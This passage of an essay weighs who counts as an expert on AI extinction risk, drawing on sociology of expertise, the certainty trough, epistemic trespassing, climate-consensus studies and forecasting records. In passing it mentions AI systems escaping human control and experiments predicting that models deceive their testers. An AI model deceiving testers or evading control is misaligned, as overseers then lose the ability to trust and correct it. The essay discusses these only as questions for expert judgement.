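Collins and Evans drew their main distinction, between interactional and contributory expertise, from their own working lives. A sociologist who spends years among physicists may learn enough to discuss their experiments with them, which is interactional expertise, but not enough to run one, which takes contributory expertise.

Qualifications matter little in this scheme. Fallout from the Chernobyl disaster reached the hills of Cumbria in northern England, and government scientists were reluctant to take advice from the local sheep farmers. The farmers had no scientific training, but they knew how their sheep behaved and how rainwater moved across the hills, and they had kept sheep near a nuclear plant for decades. Collins and Evans count them as contributory experts. They imagine that London financiers had bought the farms just before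 the accident. The financiers would have had a right to be heard as owners, but only the farmers would have had the expertise.

The same reasoning excludes many scientists. Collins and Evans think that scientists who speak outside their specialism have no more technical authority than other citizens. They also give a case where the public should have had less say. In 1984 Britain's electricity board crashed a train into a flask of the kind that carried nuclear waste, and its chairman told television viewers that if this did not convince them, nothing would. The flask survived, but other experts noted that the organisers had removed the wheels from its wagon and that there were no rails beyond the point of impact. Wheels or rails could have made the crash worse, and viewers had no way of knowing that.

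A computer-vision researcher has contributory expertise in how image-recognition models learn, but not in whether a much more capable system could evade human control. The researcher's experience might still help them judge whether someone else's experiment on a misbehaving model was well designed. Collins and Evans call this referred expertise, and find it in people who manage large scientific projects after years of research in a related field. They warn that scientists often overestimate how widely it applies.

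An alignment researcher, who works on making AI systems do what people intend, can contribute to the question of control. But the chance of extinction also depends on how companies compete and how governments respond, and the researcher may at best be able to hold a conversation about those subjects. A forecaster's contributory expertise is turning incomplete evidence into probabilities. After months of discussion with specialists, the forecaster may also be able to talk competently about AI.

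Nobody has contributory expertise in the whole question of AI risk. Collins and Evans would combine the partial experts, and they argue that only one side needs to be able to understand the other. The Persuasion Tournament came close to trying this, and its specialists' and superforecasters' estimates barely converged. Perhaps four months was too short. But the participants also had no comparable way to check each other's ideas, whereas the sheep farmers and the scientists could have tested theirs on actual sheep.

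Collins and Evans also admit that they have almost nothing to say about how to decide which fields are relevant, beyond observing that Western science accepts astronomy and rejects astrology. That decision has to come before asking who is an expert within a field. The AI debate needs help with it, because doubters who say that nobody can be an expert on AI extinction are disputing whether the field exists at all. In an early reply, *Constructing Expertise*, Rip (2003) objects to the theory's starting point, the small "core-set" of specialists whose experiments or theories bear directly on a controversy. Almost everybody agrees on who belongs to the core-set for gravitational waves, but people would have to settle much of the dispute over AI catastrophe before they could name its members.

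### Does closeness bring doubt?

*The Certainty Trough* (MacKenzie 1998) argues that people who rely on a technology can trust it more than the people who build it. Donald MacKenzie had studied the guidance systems of nuclear missiles. The people most directly involved in working out how accurate a missile was were often aware of its weak points. People who relied on the missiles but did not do the technical work were more certain. The most doubtful were opponents of the technology, such as supporters of bomber aircraft, who wanted the money spent elsewhere. On a graph of uncertainty against distance from the technical work, the committed users in the middle form a trough.

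Collins and Evans call part of this pattern "distance lends enchantment" and offer two reasons for it. Specialists constantly hear their rivals' objections, while other people get a condensed account of the research that leaves most of them out. People who have to act on the results also face yes-or-no choices, so they have little use for small uncertainties.

The trough's prediction for each group depends on the claim. If the claim is that image-recognition software is reliable, the vision researcher should have more doubts than the manager who buys the software. If the claim is that advanced AI will probably escape control, alignment researchers produce the relevant knowledge, so they should be less certain than the donors and officials who rely on their conclusions. People who resent the warnings, who could easily include a vision researcher, should be the most doubtful. Forecasters use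 knowledge that other people produce, which would place them in the trough, but scoring penalises them for overconfidence and may make them less certain than other users.

Certainty here means how sure a person is of their estimate, whether it is high or low. One person can be sure that the risk is 1%, while another is unsure whether it is 5% or 50%. Testing the prediction would require asking each person for a range as well as a number, and most of the surveys discussed so far did not report asking for a range.

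O'Donovan and colleagues cite MacKenzie and conclude that their survey supports "distance lends enchantment", because researchers closest to the technology are more uncertain about it. Their published results do not show this. They asked how much each respondent's job involves AI, and 75% answered "mostly" while about 230 people answered "slightly" or "not at all". But they don't compare how certain these groups were, and they break down written worries by gender, type of employer and several attitudes.

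The London team found a wide range of worries across the group, which doesn't show that individual researchers were uncertain. A hundred researchers who were each certain about a different danger would produce equally diverse survey results. Most respondents also worked at universities or research organisations, while companies build the most advanced systems, so it is doubtful that the sample represents the people closest to the technology.

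The survey's comparisons with the British public give the claim little support either. When asked about the data companies use to train AI, 25% of the public answered "don't know", compared with 5% of the researchers. 36% of the public did not think AI could have a positive impact on people's lives, compared with less than 1% of researchers. This could fit the far end of MacKenzie's curve, where outsiders distrust a technology, but not a simple rule that certainty grows with distance. However, the figures for the public come from other organisations' surveys, and people who answered "don't know" about training data may never have thought about it.

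The London team's hypothesis may still be right. *Experts’ and Novices’ Perception of Ignorance and Knowledge in Different Research Disciplines* (2017) found that experts in history, medicine, physics and psychology believed slightly less strongly than novices that knowledge is certain. Experts averaged 2.5 and novices 2.9, and the level of expertise accounted for only about 3% of the variation in scores.

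Doubt among insiders would not make them the best judges. Myanna Lahsen observed and interviewed climate modellers and found that they were sometimes worse than the models' users at spotting shortcomings. It was also hard to separate producers from users, because people at many sites contributed to one model. The same is true of a large AI system. Confidence does not show knowledge either. *Are economists overconfident* analysed economists' stated confidence in their answers to policy questions and found that the more ideological ones were more confident about topics that their ideology touched. Sometimes they were confident in opposite directions, so some of them must have been wrong.

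### Judging another field

If nobody is an expert in the whole question, everyone who gives a p(doom) is to some extent an epistemic trespasser, judging outside their own field. *Trespassing Onto Other Experts' Turf* (Ballantyne and Dunning, 2018) gives the example of Linus Pauling, a Nobel Prize-winning chemist who promoted vitamin C for its health benefits although medical experts denied them. Pauling could have deferred to the doctors, but Ballantyne thinks trespassing is common wherever several fields share a question, and it is then much less clear who should defer to whom. When they estimate the chance of extinction, a machine-learning author trespasses on politics and an economist trespasses on machine learning.

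Trespassing outside one's field is sometimes acceptable. Levy and Varley, in *Mind the guardrails*, require the trespasser to have relevant skills and evidence, and a good sense of how and to whom to defer. By deference they mean taking other people's opinions and the shape of the debate very seriously, even if the trespasser disagrees in the end. A vision researcher who calls extinction absurd without reading the arguments fails this test, as does an alignment researcher who ignores what economists know about how slowly firms adopt new technology.

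*Epistemic Trespassing and Expert Witness Testimony* argues that judges and jurors can often recognise when a witness is testifying outside their expertise by looking at the witness's credentials and track record. But there are no agreed credentials for estimating extinction risk, and nobody can have a track record of correctly predicting human extinction.

In his main paper on the subject, Ballantyne (2019) also allows people to dismiss a whole field. He says astrologers have evidence and skills he lacks, but that he can reject their claims because their methods are unreliable. A post on the forum LessWrong, *on epistemic trespassing and intellectual modesty*, objects that this argument convinces only people who already think the field is worthless, and that a psychologist could dismiss religion or critical theory in the same way.

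Some doubters dismiss safety researchers' estimates of AI risk as guesswork, and some safety researchers dismiss doubters as people who haven't done the reading. Dismissing astrologers as a group is justified because researchers have compared their readings with the people they were supposed to describe and found that they did no better than chance. Nobody can run a comparable test on estimates of extinction. Until someone can, neither side is entitled to dismiss the other as a group, and each argument needs its own reply.

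### Conditions for trusting a consensus

Even if every member of a group is competent, the group may agree for bad reasons. Miller (2013), in *When is consensus knowledge based?*, notes that researchers can reach a consensus because they share a bias or are fighting a common foe. Boaz Miller's answer is to ask what best explains the agreement. Shared knowledge is likely to be the best explanation when three conditions hold:

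- the members share standards of evidence and mean the same things by their terms, which Miller calls social calibration
- varied lines of evidence seem to support the same conclusion
- the people who agree are socially diverse

Each condition is a matter of degree, and a group can meet one without meeting the others. The conditions also help clarify what it means to accuse someone of manufacturing consensus. An organiser who invites people from one circle reduces diversity, and an organiser who asks a vague question lets people appear to agree while meaning different things.

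Safety researchers who agree do not always share standards. Bo, Aoyagui and colleagues (2026), in *Studying People to Study AI*, surveyed 93 people working on AI safety or ethics and interviewed 17. Participants agreed that the field needs more evidence of AI's effects on people, but not on which studies of people produce valid evidence. Technical researchers tended to value such studies less and worked less often with other disciplines. Alignment researchers alone probably have more uniform standards, but they are a less diverse group. Even field leaders at the Summit on Existential Security differed in how they understood its question about catastrophe.

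Safety researchers draw on varied evidence, including theoretical arguments about the goals of advanced systems, experiments on existing models and comparisons with other technologies. These could all support the conclusion that powerful AI will be hard to control, but none of them measures how often loss of control would end in extinction. Agreement on a high probability of extinction therefore depends on a judgement that people often make after reading the same essays.

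The field is weakest on diversity because it is insular and tied to effective altruism. Even Bo and colleagues, who recruited people from several disciplines, had a sample that was 91% North American or European. But Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio came to their fears after long careers in mainstream machine learning, so their agreement with the safety field is stronger evidence than that of two more people who entered through its fellowships.

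The sceptics are much more diverse. They include superforecasters, professors of machine learning, scholars of discrimination and officials who want America to build AI faster. But Miller's warning about a common foe applies to them. A researcher who thinks talk of extinction distracts from harm to workers and a lobbyist who thinks such talk invites regulation may both attack "doomers" without sharing any evidence about the risk.

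The sceptics also differ in their reasons. Ambartsoumean and Yampolskiy's catalogue of sceptical arguments includes the views that superintelligence is hundreds of years away, that the future is too uncertain to think about usefully, and that AI will fail in small ways first, giving people time to learn. Someone who believes the second cannot consistently be sure of the first. The case for the first has also weakened, since even the superforecasters now give a median date of 2047 for artificial general intelligence. Ambartsoumean and Yampolskiy oppose the sceptics, so they may have made them look more confused than they are.

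They also cite Rohin Shah, a safety researcher, as saying there is a 90% chance of things going well by default. That leaves up to a 10% chance of things going badly, twice ESPAI's median for extinction or permanent disempowerment. If Shah counts as a sceptic, the sceptics don't all think the risk is negligible. Many agree only that other people exaggerate it.

Neither side's agreement meets all three conditions well. The safety researchers come closest when they claim that powerful AI will be hard to control, and the sceptics come closest when they make the compatible claim that nobody has a reliable way to calculate the risk.

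### What a well-founded consensus looks like

Climate science offers a better example of how to measure expert agreement. The historian Naomi Oreskes (2004) examined 928 abstracts of papers on global climate change published between 1993 and 2003. Three-quarters accepted, explicitly or by implication, that human activity was warming the planet, and none rejected this view. The remaining quarter dealt with methods or ancient climates and took no position.

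William Anderegg and colleagues (2010) counted people instead of papers. They listed 1,372 climate researchers who had contributed to the UN climate panel or signed statements for or against its conclusions. About 34% had signed statements of dissent. The team had searched for such statements, so this figure doesn't measure the share of dissenters in the profession. When they kept only researchers with at least 20 publications on climate, the share fell to about 10%, and among the 200 most published it was 2.5%.

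John Cook and colleagues (2016) compared several studies of expert agreement on climate change and found that between 90% and 100% of publishing climate scientists agreed that humans are causing recent warming, with many of the results near 97%. Agreement rose with expertise. In one survey they discuss, 47% of economic geologists thought that human activity was a significant cause of warming, compared with 97% (75 of 77) of the climatologists who published mostly on climate change. The Oregon Petition got its long list of names by accepting signatures from people with little expertise in climate science.

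These studies measure expertise by publications on climate, but climate sceptics have long accused journals of keeping dissenters out. If that were true, a long publication list would partly be a reward for agreeing, and agreement would rise with measured expertise whatever the truth about the climate. People who think climate change is trivial may also be less likely to become climatologists. A survey of AI safety leaders is circular in the same way.

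Climate scientists can answer the charge that their agreement is manufactured because their theories made predictions that outsiders could check against measurements, which don't depend on who edits the journals. Skeptical Science, a website that Cook founded, lists several. Modellers fed data about the eruption of Mount Pinatubo into their models and correctly predicted the climate's response. They also predicted that the Arctic would warm faster than the rest of the planet, that nights would warm more than days, and that the stratosphere would cool. The cooling is especially useful evidence because a brighter sun would have warmed the stratosphere as well as the ground.

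AI safety researchers, like climatologists, can test some of their ideas by making predictions, such as that a model will deceive its testers under certain conditions. But no such test shows how often misbehaviour would lead to extinction, so their estimates of catastrophic risk mostly lack the independent support that keeps climatologists' agreement from being circular.

In ESPAI, people who had thought more about AI tended to be more worried about it, but those with the longest careers were slightly less worried. Whether experts are more worried than average therefore depends on which kind of experience counts as expertise.

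Comparing AI safety with the 97% consensus among climate scientists is a little unfair to AI safety, because the 97% concerns the cause of warming that has already happened. Climate scientists would agree far less on the probability that warming will destroy civilisation, so even a mature science with excellent data may have no consensus on its worst case.

Climatologists had strong evidence and still faced rivals who wanted to be counted as experts. Lahsen (2005), in *Technocracy, Democracy, and U.S. Climate Politics*, describes how political interests instigated an important part of the media campaigns that shaped Americans' understanding of the climate threat. She uses this to argue for limits on who takes part in technical decisions, because well-funded groups can take advantage of a more open process, even if opening it sounds democratic.

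### Keeping score

A track record looks like a fairer test of expertise, because neither side decides whether a prediction comes true. Benjamin Todd scored eighteen months of AI forecasts in *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (October 2026). Superforecasters and the public underestimated progress the most, AI experts underestimated it less, and company leaders slightly overestimated it. Superforecasters predicted that OpenAI and Anthropic would together be earning $90 billion a year by the end of 2026, but the companies had reached $100 billion by July. Todd, who was more optimistic about progress than most, expected AI to score 32% on a hard mathematics benchmark by the end of the year, but it reached 94% by September.

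These results weaken Narayanan and Kapoor's case for preferring superforecasters to AI experts, at least on the pace of progress.

Someone still has to choose which forecasts to score. Todd co-founded 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation that encourages people to work on AI risk, and a sceptic might have picked different questions. The questions also overlap. Benchmark scores and company revenue both rise when AI improves quickly, so eighteen months of results may amount to only a few independent tests. In a period of rapid progress, a group that always predicts rapid progress will score well even if it has no skill. Company leaders also have an advantage because they know their own plans and can help make their predictions come true.

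Skill at predicting what AI can do may not carry over to predicting catastrophe. Someone who forecasts benchmark scores can extend a trend, see the result within months and correct the method. There is no trend in AI catastrophes to extend, and whether one happens depends on both the technology and how people respond to it.

The LEAP panel's figures give a rough idea of how much knowledge of the pace could help. Its median estimate of an AI catastrophe by 2100 was 2% if progress is slow and 10% if it is rapid. Suppose these are the only two possibilities and that *r* is the chance of rapid progress. Then

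chance of catastrophe = *r* × 10% + (1 − *r*) × 2%

If the risk of existential catastrophe is 10% with rapid AI progress and 2% without it, someone who gives rapid progress a 20% chance gets an estimate of 3.6%. Someone who raises that chance to 80% after a run of good forecasts gets 8.4%. Disagreement about the pace of progress can therefore change the estimate by at most a factor of five. The two sides of the adversarial collaboration differed by a factor of about 170, so on these figures most of the gap must come from disagreement about what happens once powerful AI exists, and no one has a track record on that.

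Track records are still useful. Groups that have repeatedly underestimated AI should give more weight to the possibility of rapid progress, and their estimates of the danger should probably rise a little. But forecasting revenue and benchmark results well doesn't qualify company leaders to say whether their products are safe.

### Reporting the disagreement

Since no test identifies the right experts, some assessments try to describe the disagreement without deciding who is right. Climate scientists have wanted this too, even though they agree on the main question. In slides on climate science, Smith (2012) called for every large project, such as Britain's national climate projections, to include an official minority opinion, or at least to publish the reviewers' comments. A minority opinion makes it harder to manufacture consensus, because people who lose an argument inside the group can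 still put their case to readers.

The most ambitious attempt for AI is the *International AI Safety Report*, which grew out of a summit that the British government held in 2023. Yoshua Bengio chairs it, and more than 100 experts contributed to the second edition, published in February 2026. About thirty countries, along with the UN, the European Union and the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development, nominated members of an advisory panel. A separate team of specialists wrote the text, and senior advisers commented on it. The experts kept full control of the content, so the governments had no veto.

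This arrangement brought together people who, in other settings, reject one another's claims to expertise. The senior advisers for the first full edition, in January 2025, included Hinton and Stuart Russell, who have both warned of extinction, and Arvind Narayanan, who thinks estimates of its probability are useless to governments. Thomas Dietterich, who refused to answer ESPAI, was also an adviser, and Sayash Kapoor was one of the writers. None of them had to accept the others' estimates to take part.

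They could do so because the report does not give a single probability of catastrophe. It sets out the evidence on each risk and notes where that evidence is thin and where experts disagree. It reports that some experts think loss of control is implausible, while others think it likely enough to deserve attention because the harm would be so severe. Readers learn what the dispute is about, which neither a median nor a list of signatures would show.

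The method has weaknesses. The report's chair, Bengio, is one of the best-known people warning of catastrophe, and a chair has some influence over which disagreements get space. Selection by governments also favours people officials already know. A minister who reads that "some experts" find loss of control implausible cannot tell whether that means a few people or half the field, and the report has no signed minority opinions of the kind Smith wanted.
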